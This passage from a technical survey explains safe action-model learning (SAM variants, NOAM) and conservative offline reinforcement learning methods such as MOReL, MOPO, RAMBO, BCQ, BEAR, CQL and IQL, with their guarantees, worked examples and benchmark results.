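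$$m \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon\,\eta}\left(2 \ln 3\,|A|\,|F| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

As before, $\epsilon$ is the share of future problems that may go without a plan, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If each reading is present 30% of the time, independently of the others, any two readings are both present 9% of the time. The bound is then about 11 times as high as for a complete log. If each reading is present 10% of the time, the bound is 100 times as high.

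The experiments match this closely. In a ferry domain, the algorithm needed 4 logged actions to learn all the preconditions when the states were complete, 42 when it had 30% of the readings and 355 when it had 10%. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, it needed 6, 55 and 563. These tests removed readings at random. A sensor that fails whenever the tailgate opens would break the assumption, and the algorithm could not remove the precondition even with an enormous log.

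Le and colleagues also ran PI-SAM on ten benchmarks with one to ten trajectories each. They checked individual actions in three test trajectories per domain, a small sample, and did not measure the share of problems solved. PI-SAM's models permitted 80% to 100% of the actions that worked and none that didn't. FAMA, which Juba and colleagues had used for comparison, has no safety guarantee. Its models permitted similar shares of the working actions, but in one domain 23% of the actions its model permitted were invalid.

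A companion algorithm, EPI-SAM, also uses evidence spanning several actions. Suppose a package is on the ground, the truck's crew performs two actions, and the package is then on the truck, with no record of the state in between. One of the two actions must have put it there, but an ordinary action model cannot express this uncertainty. EPI-SAM therefore gives the remaining explanations to a *conformant* planner, which looks for a plan that reaches the goal under all of them. Repeating both actions in the same order would be such a plan, if their preconditions hold. Le and colleagues prove that EPI-SAM can solve every problem that any other safe method can solve. But conformant planning is harder than ordinary planning, and their experiments used only a simplified version of EPI-SAM that produces an ordinary action model.

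### Effects that depend on the situation

Some actions have an effect only under certain conditions. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. If the log contains one such reaction, basic SAM learning lists it as an effect on every patient. The algorithm can also miss a danger if the reaction occurs only in patients who have both the blood type and asthma. When the log contains some patients with only the blood type and others with only asthma, the algorithm drops both preconditions, and the model predicts no reaction in a patient who has both.

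Conditional-SAM starts with every possible trigger for every possible effect, where each trigger has at most a number of literals that the designer sets. It crosses off a trigger if the trigger was present and the effect did not follow, or if the effect occurred without it. The second rule is valid only if each effect has a single trigger.

Suppose the designer allows triggers of one literal, and the only patient who had a reaction had both the rare blood type and asthma. If data from other patients have ruled out everything else, those two remain as candidate triggers. The model permits the medicine for patients with neither condition and predicts no reaction. It also permits the medicine for patients with both and correctly predicts a reaction, so a separate constraint has to forbid the treatment. For patients with exactly one of the conditions, the result is uncertain, and the model doesn't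 permit the medicine unless they already have the reaction.

The predictions are again exact, but the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the size of the triggers. With 30 facts, each effect has 61 possible triggers of at most one literal, 1,801 of at most two and 34,281 of at most three. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues prove that no safe method can avoid this exponential growth in data.

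They tested Conditional-SAM on six benchmarks, training on four fifths of the trajectories (100 in most domains). The learned models solved every problem in three domains, 25% in a city-traffic domain, fewer than 20% in one about packing briefcases and none in the puzzle Nurikabe. With these larger logs, the city-traffic and briefcase models permitted at least 99% of the actions that worked, but their preconditions were so complicated that the planners ran out of time or memory. A lack of data, which Jewett and colleagues blamed for similar failures, therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

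### Wrong readings and random outcomes

Errors in the log are worse than gaps, because more data can make the problem worse for SAM learning. If 1% of the readings of a fact are wrong, a real precondition will look false before about one use in 100. After 300 uses, there is a 95% chance that the algorithm has permanently deleted it. NOLAM (for true-or-false facts) and PlanMiner tolerate noisy logs, but Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues point out that neither guarantees that its plans will work.

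Random outcomes require a different kind of guarantee. If a gripper sometimes drops the package, a plan can fail even if the model is perfect. In *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, Juba and Stern (2022) present SAM+, an algorithm that learns an interval for each probability instead of a fixed effect. With high probability, the intervals contain all the real values. If the gripper held the package in 90 of 100 logged attempts, for example, a standard statistical bound called Hoeffding's inequality puts its real success rate between 76% and 100% with at least 95% confidence. With 9,000 successes in 10,000 attempts, the range narrows to between 88.6% and 91.4%.

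Juba and Stern prove that planning with the learned model reaches goals almost as often as the policies that produced the log, or more often. If the operators delivered 70% of their packages, the agent will deliver close to 70% or more. The computing time and the number of trajectories needed are both polynomial. But the guarantee is much weaker than soundness. It doesn't cover any particular plan or limit how bad a failure can be, so a failure could be a late package or a broken one.

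Juba and Stern's result also depends on the assumption that different parts of the state change independently of each other. Suppose that one drive in ten includes a jolt that both opens the tailgate and knocks over the package. A model that treats these as independent events, each with a probability of 10%, gives them a 1% chance of happening together, when the real chance is 10%. In *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, Deng and Juba (2026) return to the problem of learning models of random environments automatically.

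### Learning by trial and error

All these methods depend on a log that somebody else has produced. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) presents NOAM, an agent that starts without a log and collects its own data. It keeps two models. The risk-averse model comes from the improved version of Numeric SAM and permits only actions that are certain to work. The optimistic model permits everything at first and adds restrictions when actions fail. For numeric preconditions, the optimistic model draws boundaries that separate the failures from the successes.

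For each new problem, NOAM first looks for a plan with the risk-averse model. If it finds none, it carries out a plan from the optimistic model, which may fail. If this doesn't solve the problem either, it explores, preferring actions whose outcome it cannot work out in advance. For example, suppose loading has worked with two packages on board and failed with twelve because of the number of packages. Loading with fifteen must also fail, because if it worked with two and fifteen, it would have to work with twelve. Loading with eight could work or fail, so trying it would be informative.

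NOAM therefore has to allow failed actions and plans that break down halfway. In the experiments, one round of exploration ended after 100 successful steps or 50,000 failed attempts. Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues assume that the agent notices every failure and that a failed action leaves the world unchanged. These assumptions are reasonable for a truck whose doors won't close on an overfull load, but not for a robot that may fall down a staircase. The researchers also prove that the risk-averse model's best numeric preconditions are still the convex hull of the successes, so failures never make the model more permissive, as with true-or-false facts.

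They tested NOAM on nine benchmarks, including two crafting tasks from the video game Minecraft. After 80 training problems per domain, they used each model separately to solve new problems:

| Domain | Solved with risk-averse model | Solved with optimistic model | Inapplicable plans from optimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 97% | 97% | 3% |
| Depots (warehouse) | 71% | 94% | 1% |
| Driverlog (truck driving) | 53% | 100% | 0% |
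| Farmland | 95% | 91% | 5% |
| Minecraft pogo stick | 81% | 24% | 76% |
| Minecraft wooden sword | 96% | 93% | 7% |
| Rovers | 50% | 88% | 0% |
| Sailing | 71% | 63% | 17% |
| Satellite | 24% | 71% | 2% |

The risk-averse model never produced an inapplicable plan. It solved 96% of the sword problems even though it permitted actions in only 22% of the states where they would have worked. A planner needs only one permitted route to the goal, so a very strict model can still be useful. In Driverlog, all of the risk-averse model's failures were time-outs. It may have permitted enough actions to solve those problems, but its long lists of inequalities made planning slow.

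The sword task also shows how the risk-averse model can predict correctly despite learning a wrong effect. Crafting adds four sticks to the inventory, but during training the agent always started with none, so both models learned that the action sets the number of sticks to four. The risk-averse model also required the number to be zero beforehand, so its predictions were right. The optimistic model lacked this requirement and predicted four sticks even when the agent already had some.

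The researchers also trained PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on the two Minecraft tasks with the same limits on each episode. PPO solved 61% of the sword problems and 1% of the pogo-stick problems, compared with 96% and 81% with NOAM's risk-averse model.

They also measured what each part of NOAM contributes during training. On the pogo-stick task, the full system solved 75% of the training problems, compared with 24% when it explored at random. But a version without the risk-averse model did better than the full system in two domains, solving 66% of the problems in Rovers, compared with 56%, and 44% in Satellite, compared with 40%. Plans from the risk-averse model contain only actions that are certain to work, so the agent learns nothing from them about when actions are applicable.

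## Learned simulators that cut off or penalise the unknown

NOAM improves by trying actions that may fail. *Offline reinforcement learning* is for settings where that is too dangerous or expensive. The agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset, without further trials in the environment. The usual test problems are simulated robots that run or hop, and their states consist of joint angles and speeds instead of true-or-false facts. Like a truck's fuel level, these quantities can take more values than any log could contain, so the world model has to generalise, and the method has to estimate where the model's generalisations are reliable.

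Most model-based methods in this field follow four steps:

1. Fit an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that each predict the next state from the current state and action. They learn from the same data but start from different random weights.
2. Find where the predictions are unreliable, usually by measuring how much the networks disagree. They tend to agree where data are plentiful, while elsewhere nothing forces them to (though they can also agree on a wrong answer).
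3. Alter the simulated world in the unreliable places so that going there no longer looks attractive.
4. Train a policy inside the altered simulator with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

### A state with no way out

The strictest version of the third step comes from Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*. Their method relies on an *unknown state-action detector*, which sorts state-action pairs as follows:

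$$U^{\alpha}(s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{known} & \text{if } D_{TV}\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a),\, P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big) \le \alpha \text{ can be guaranteed,} \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat P$ is the model's distribution over next states and $P$ is the real one. $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. A pair that is not in the data can still be known if it is close enough to recorded pairs. A pair can be unknown even if the model happens to be right about it, because the label depends on what the designer can guarantee.

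MOReL adds an artificial state called HALT to the simulator. Every unknown pair leads to HALT, no action leads out, and the agent receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step there. Known pairs keep their predicted results and ordinary rewards. Future rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so being in HALT is worth $-\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The theory sets $\kappa$ to $R_{\max}$, the size of the largest possible reward or penalty. With $\gamma = 0.99$, HALT is then worth $-100R_{\max}$, as bad as the worst possible outcome in the real environment. The model's predictions for unknown actions no longer affect the policy, however good they are.

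As a result, the simulator cannot make any policy look much better than it really is. Kidambi and colleagues also bound what the agent loses by being so cautious. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy in the real environment, $\hat\pi$ the best one in the simulator, and $J$ the real discounted return, then, leaving aside errors about the starting state,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{4\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

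where $T$ is the number of steps before $\pi^*$ first comes to an unknown pair. The $\alpha$ term is the cost of small model errors in the known region, and the other term is the cost of missing data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, missing data cost at most $1.3R_{\max}$ if the best policy stays in known territory for 500 steps. If it leaves after 10 steps, the bound is $181R_{\max}$, which is nearly meaningless because the best and worst conceivable policies differ by only $200R_{\max}$. The $\alpha$ term is demanding too. Even $\alpha = 0.001$ allows a loss of about $40R_{\max}$.

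A better algorithm could not avoid much of the loss caused by missing data. Kidambi and colleagues construct environments in which every method that learns from the same dataset loses as much as MOReL, up to a logarithmic factor. Data quality also mattered in their experiments. A simulated hopping robot scored 3,642 when MOReL learned from a partly trained policy's runs and 2,354 when it learned from a random policy's runs.

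The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the working version of MOReL, which has no guarantee about the model's error. This version trains four networks and labels a pair unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a tuned threshold. Still, on four simulated robots, the policy's score in the pessimistic simulator never rose much above its real score. Without HALT, performance on three of the robots could fall sharply after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement.

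### A price on uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, leave unknown regions open but charge the agent for entering them. They replace the reward $r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the price. The justification starts with an exact formula for how far a policy's return in the model differs from its real return. Whenever the model predicts the wrong next state, the rewards to be expected from the predicted state may differ from those to be expected from the real one. The formula adds up these differences along the simulated run. If $u$ is never smaller than the model's error, each difference is at most $c\,u$, where $c$ limits how much future reward can depend on the state. With $\lambda = \gamma c$, the penalised return is therefore never higher than the real one.

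Write $\eta$ for the real return, $\tilde\eta$ for the penalised return and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ for the total discounted uncertainty that policy $\pi$ meets in the model. If $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalised return, then for every other policy $\pi$

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde\eta(\pi) \;\ge\; \eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi).$$

The factor of two arises because the model's estimate of $\pi$'s return may be too low by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. The agent therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where $u$ is small, which normally includes the policy that collected the data. But this guarantee is about average return, so unlike soundness, it doesn't rule out an occasional disaster.

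Suppose a known action is worth 1, and the networks' predictions for it agree. For an unseen action they predict 5 on average, with a disagreement of 3. At $\lambda = 1$ the unseen action scores $5 - 3 = 2$, so the agent takes it. At $\lambda = 2$ it scores $5 - 6 = -1$, so the agent stays with the known action. A hard cut-off with a threshold below 3 rules out the unseen action even if the average prediction is 500. If the unseen action is really worth 4, the cut-off leaves the agent 3 worse off than if it had taken it. If it is really worth $-10$, the agent with $\lambda = 1$ ends up 11 worse off than with the known action. The prediction was 15 too high, and the penalty of $3\lambda$ covers that error only if $\lambda \ge 5$.

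In practice, Yu and colleagues set $u$ to the largest spread that any network outputs for its own prediction. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they choose $\lambda$ by tuning. A network can also output a wide spread because the outcome is truly random, which more data would not change. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), later methods of this type typically use disagreement within the ensemble. That measures *epistemic uncertainty*, which does shrink with more data. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make such methods perform worse.

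Yu and colleagues argue that a penalty lets the agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground. They tested this with data from a two-legged robot that had learned to run, and changed the reward so that the robot also had to jump. MOPO's policy scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best run in the data under the new reward and 2,971 for the same algorithm without a penalty. When an ant-like robot had to run at a 30-degree angle instead of straight ahead, MOPO scored 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded run and 14 without the penalty.

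The penalty also works for agents that search for a good sequence of actions at each step instead of training a policy in advance. *WOMBET* (2026) subtracts the penalty during this search, which again gives a lower bound on the real return.

### Training the simulator against the policy

A third design needs no estimate of uncertainty. In *RAMBO-RL*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) alternate between improving the policy inside the model and changing the model so that the policy earns less. The model minimises

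$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda V^{\pi} - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \hat T(s', r \mid s, a)\big],$$

where $V^\pi$ is the current policy's value in the model and the other term rewards accurate predictions of the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. In the experiments $\lambda$ was at most 0.0003, so accuracy dominates wherever there are data. Elsewhere nothing counteracts the pressure to lower the policy's value. In the example above, training would push the predicted 5 down because no record contradicts a lower number.

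*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) provides the theory. Its method chooses the policy with the best worst-case return among all models that fit the data closely enough. If the real environment is one of the models considered, this policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover. RAMBO only approximates this calculation. Its average score on twelve robot datasets fell from 68.9 to 57.9 without the adversarial updates, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. But on some datasets it did best with the adversarial term switched off.

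*A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) describes ARMOR, a variant for organisations that already have a working policy. ARMOR maximises the new policy's worst-case improvement in performance over the existing one, across a set of models. Keeping the existing policy gives an improvement of zero in every model, so the chosen policy's worst-case improvement cannot be negative. If the real environment is among the models, the new policy should therefore be no worse than the old one.

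### The worst of the models that fit

The HALT state and the reward penalty can also be understood as planning against an unfavourable model. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, set out the connection. If $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the set of models that fit the data, a strictly conservative planner solves

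$$\max_\pi \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{D}}} J(\pi, m).$$

Ni and colleagues prove that, for algorithms that consider only recorded actions, the models in this set agree with the data on every recorded pair and send every other pair to a dead end, where the reward could be anything within the allowed range. In the worst of these models, the agent receives the lowest possible reward forever once it reaches the dead end. MOReL's simulator has the same structure, except that it trusts its learned model on all known pairs, not just recorded ones.

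A reward penalty corresponds to a softer worst case. Instead of admitting some models and excluding others, the planner considers every model but adds a cost for those further from the best fit $\hat m$. If this cost is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, the worst case for a single step is

$$\min_m \big\{ \mathbb{E}_m[V] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, \hat m) \big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\hat m}\big[e^{-V/\beta}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}_{\hat m}[V] - \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat m}[V]}{2\beta}.$$

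The result is roughly the expected value minus a penalty for spread, as in MOPO. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023) prove in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* that a class of these softened problems is exactly equivalent to risk-averse planning.

In the earlier example, suppose the ensemble consists of two equally credible networks that predict 8 and 2 for the unseen action. Their average is 5 and their standard deviation is 3. The softened worst case is about 4.6 at $\beta = 10$ and 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, and it approaches the lower prediction, 2, as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. MOPO's penalty gives exactly 2 at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 2$ it gives $-1$, which is below both predictions. A score that low makes sense only if the data also fit models with lower predictions that are missing from the ensemble, which is quite likely with so few networks.

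### Why simulated runs became short

Model errors tend to grow over a simulated run, because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. Even if they didn't, a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step would leave only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, reduced the problem by starting each simulated run from a recorded state and stopping it after $k$ steps. They developed this for agents that continue to collect data, but MOPO and RAMBO adopted it for fixed datasets. Their bound on the real return simplifies to

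$$\eta(\pi) \ge \eta_k(\pi) - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k}\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the estimated return with $k$-step runs, $r_{\max}$ the largest reward, $\epsilon_\pi$ the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data, and $\epsilon_m$ the model's error per step under the new policy. Longer runs depend less on the old policy's behaviour but accumulate more model error. Under this bound with $\gamma = 0.99$, the best length is about 70 steps if $\epsilon_m$ is half of $\epsilon_\pi$, 11 steps if it is 90% of $\epsilon_\pi$, and zero if the two are equal, which means not using the model. Offline methods use very short runs, typically one to five steps for MOPO, although the tasks can last 1,000 steps.

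Short runs leave out later rewards, so the algorithm adds an estimate of the final state's value. It corrects that estimate only when a simulated step *starts* from that state. If runs stop after five steps, a state at least five steps from every recorded one can appear only at the end of a run, so its estimate stays uncorrected. Training then favours policies that lead to overrated states, and the error spreads to the estimates for other states.

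Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. Because a perfect model has no uncertainty, the penalties became zero, and the methods failed on most tasks even though a perfect model should have made learning easier. The value estimates implied rewards of around 100 million, while the rewards in the simulated runs stayed below 10. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties had mainly been suppressing this overestimation, rather than errors in the model as their designers believed. Good benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a penalty identifies where the model is wrong.

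HALT partly avoids the problem because its value is fixed rather than estimated. Ni and colleagues say this is why MOReL could use runs of up to 500 steps. More recent methods have returned to long runs. ADM-v2, from 2026, simulates whole tasks of 1,000 steps and keeps an uncertainty penalty, while Ni and colleagues' own method, NEUBAY, has no penalty and stops a run only when uncertainty becomes too high. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another remedy, which is to predict a whole stretch of the trajectory at once instead of feeding each prediction into the next. A system in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines such a model with an uncertainty penalty similar to MOReL's.

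### Scores then and now

Most of these methods have results on the D4RL benchmark. Its locomotion part consists of the twelve robot datasets on which Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO. In 2020, Kidambi and colleagues reported an average of 64.4 for MOReL and 36.6 for MOPO. Two years later, RAMBO scored 68.9, the highest in Rigter and colleagues' comparison. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The following averages come from Ni and colleagues, except the MC-ETM score, which comes from *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

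| Method | Approach | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| VIPO | trains the model to match values as well as next states | 83.6 |
| SUMO | penalises distance from the nearest recorded data | 81.5 |
| ADMPO | predicts several steps ahead at once | 81.0 |
| MC-ETM | cuts off unfamiliar pairs and penalises disagreement about value elsewhere | 80.8 |
| MOBILE | penalises disagreement about value | 80.0 |
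| MOPO | penalises the predicted spread | 70.3 |
| RAMBO | trains the model against the policy | 68.9 |

MC-ETM combines the two designs from 2020, the cut-off and the penalty. Its bound on the loss has one term for uncertainty inside the trusted region and another for the chance that the best policy leaves it. Fang and colleagues call MC-ETM's results state of the art, but their comparison doesn't include VIPO, SUMO or ADMPO. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also treats the cut-off and the penalty as parts that designers can combine.

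Implementation and tuning affect scores far more than the choice between the leading methods does. In 2022, Rigter and colleagues listed an average of 34.5 for MOPO, half its current figure on the same version of the datasets. Results also depend heavily on the task. In that comparison, MOPO and MOReL scored zero in all six mazes that an ant-like robot had to cross, while IQL, a method without a world model, averaged 63. Model-based methods have since improved on mazes. Ni and colleagues report 64.9 for the best one, LEQ, on a later test with six mazes.

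Tuning is usually not fully offline. Ni and colleagues note that researchers commonly choose settings such as $\lambda$ by running the finished policies in the real environment. A hospital with a dangerous staircase would want to avoid such trials. When Rigter and colleagues chose RAMBO's settings without them, its average score fell from 68.9 to 65.5.

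## Keeping policies and value estimates inside the data

Many offline methods work without a simulator. They learn a *Q-function*, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. The standard algorithm, *Q-learning*, goes through the recorded steps and moves each estimate towards a target:

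$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ come from the data, but the maximum covers every action available in $s'$, including actions nobody took there.

This maximum is subject to the optimizer's curse. If ten unseen actions each have a true value of 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.54. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the recorded action that led to $s'$ is then overestimated by about 1.52, and the next round of updates passes most of this error back to the previous step. Other states add more errors. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) show in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* that the total error after each round is at most that round's new error plus $\gamma$ times the largest earlier error at the next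 state. If every round can add an error of $\delta$, this bound approaches $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\delta$ here.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) showed how much an offline agent's performance can suffer because it cannot correct such overestimates through new trials. Two agents learned to control a simulated hopping robot, using the same algorithm and the same data at the same time. The only difference was that one of them collected the data, and the other did much worse in every trial. Another agent learned from a million steps by an expert, but it soon switched to actions that the expert never took and that its Q-function overrated, and it failed at the task.

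More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. When Kumar, Tucker and colleagues trained an agent on increasing amounts of expert data for a running robot, its real returns stayed negative while its value estimates were hugely positive. Ordinary algorithms often did well on data from a random policy, which leaves no action untried. This suggests that the main cause is unseen actions, not a shortage of data.

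### Choosing among likely actions

The simplest repair is to take the maximum only over recorded actions. Fujimoto and colleagues call this *batch-constrained* Q-learning:

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a').$$

If actions have fixed results and the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ consists of whole trajectories, this rule finds the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data, and it can do better than any recorded run. If one porter drove quickly to the lift and slowly from there to the ward, and another drove the first half slowly and the second quickly, the learned policy combines the two quick halves.

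A robot arm with continuous movements almost never repeats an action exactly, so its log contains about one action per state. The practical algorithm, BCQ, therefore trains a generative model $G$ to produce actions similar to those in the data. In each state, it draws $n$ candidates from $G$, lets a second network $\xi$ adjust each one by at most $\Phi$, and takes the candidate with the highest value:

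$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a_i + \xi(s, a_i)} Q\big(s,\, a_i + \xi(s,a_i)\big), \qquad a_1, \dots, a_n \sim G(s).$$

BCQ imitates the data when $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when both are very large. It also trains two Q-functions and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which discourages actions that lead to unfamiliar states.

In the 2018 experiments, BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task. It did far better than one demonstrator, an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. However, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported that the offline methods of the time, when trained on data from a single policy, failed to outperform that policy.

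### Rare actions and missing actions

Suppose porters at a junction send the robot down a long corridor 95% of the time and down a short one 5% of the time. The long corridor is worth 5 points and the short one 10. The log contains hundreds of trips through each, so both values are well known.

A policy that imitates the porters earns 5.25 points on average. A *distribution constraint* lets the robot depart somewhat from the porters' habits but keeps its action frequencies similar to theirs. If the KL divergence from the porters' policy is capped at 0.5, the robot can take the short corridor about 38% of the time and earns 6.9 points. A *support constraint* allows any action the porters took often enough to count as observed, so the robot can take the short corridor every time and earn 10 points.

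Kumar, Tucker and colleagues define the permitted policies with a threshold $\epsilon$. If $\beta$ is the policy that collected the data, then

$$\Pi_\epsilon = \{\pi : \pi(a \mid s) = 0 \text{ whenever } \beta(a \mid s) < \epsilon\}.$$

The short corridor is available at $\epsilon = 0.02$ but not at $\epsilon = 0.1$. A lower threshold permits better policies but also allows actions supported by less data. Using a threshold differs most from using a distribution constraint when the data come from a nearly random policy. It may then be clear from the log which actions are good, but a policy that has to match the log's action frequencies will still act almost at random.

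Kumar, Tucker and colleagues argue that BCQ in effect imposes a distribution constraint. In the corridor example, ten draws from a generative model that matches the porters' choices have a 40% chance of including the short corridor. With 100 draws, the chance rises to 99%.

Their own algorithm, BEAR, aims for a support constraint. The data-collecting policy is usually unknown, so BEAR compares samples of its actions with samples from the new policy:

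$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi}\Big[\min_j Q_j(s,a)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{MMD}(\mathcal{D}(s), \pi(\cdot \mid s))\big] \le 0.05.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(s)$ is the data's actions in state $s$, and the minimum is over several Q-functions. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is small when samples from two groups are about as similar across the groups as within them. With only four or five samples per group, it depends mostly on whether the actions lie in the same region and much less on how often each occurs.

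In 2019, BEAR clearly outperformed BCQ on data from partly trained policies, and it also learned from random data, where BCQ did poorly. Replacing MMD with a KL constraint lowered BEAR's scores on data from partly trained policies, even after careful tuning. But *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the evidence for MMD as a measure of support is mainly experimental, and it reports that BEAR was numerically unstable on some narrow datasets. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues themselves saw performance decline in some long training runs.

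### Pushing down the values of unseen actions

BCQ and BEAR restrict which actions the policy can choose. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change the value estimates instead. Their method, CQL, minimises

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \beta}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big].$$

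The last term is the ordinary Q-learning loss. The logarithm is close to the highest value in each state, so minimising it lowers the values of whichever actions currently look best. The term after it raises the values of recorded actions. These two effects largely cancel out for recorded actions, but the values of unseen actions are only lowered.

If $\alpha$ is large enough, the estimated value of the learned policy is, with high probability, no higher than its real value in any recorded state. This bound applies to the average over the policy's actions, so CQL can still overestimate the value of a single action. The basic proof also assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the data, so it doesn't cover the actions that cause the trouble.

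When CQL pushes down the actions of a particular policy $\pi$, and the choice has no later consequences, its estimate for an action is the real value minus

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right).$$

This penalty is $19\alpha$ for a policy that always takes the short corridor and about $0.05\alpha$ for one that always takes the long corridor. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the short corridor still looks better, with 6.2 points against 4.99. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the short corridor drops to 0.5 points, against 4.97 for the long one, although the log contains hundreds of successful trips through the short corridor. So CQL penalises rare actions as well as missing ones, much like a distribution constraint. Consistent with this, CQL's scores in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) fell as the researchers mixed more random data into expert data.

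In 2020, CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods, and it was the only method to beat plain imitation on several datasets of human behaviour. Such scores depend on the implementation as well as the idea. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) improved CQL significantly by changing the learning rate, the activation function and the number of sampled actions. Removing the feature of the policy network that keeps actions within their allowed range reduced performance by 17%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how to adjust the penalty's strength during training so that the value estimates do not become uselessly low.

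Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared what happens when a designer sets each kind of caution to its maximum. BCQ and CQL take the most common recorded action, which is a sensible fallback if the data came from competent operators. An agent with a penalty on estimated uncertainty, as in MOPO, seeks the lowest estimated uncertainty. If the estimate is wrongly low somewhere, the agent goes there, and a larger penalty makes this worse.

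### Never evaluating an unseen action

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the problem by never computing the value of an unseen action during training. Their method, IQL, learns a second function $V(s)$, which estimates how good the better recorded actions in a state are. It trains the two functions with

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2\Big], \quad u = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

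$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the first formula makes $V(s)$ the average value of the recorded actions. A higher $\tau$ gives more weight to actions that are better than $V(s)$, which pulls $V(s)$ upwards. The result is called an *expectile*. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V(s)$ approaches the value of the best action in the support, even though the calculation never takes a maximum over actions.

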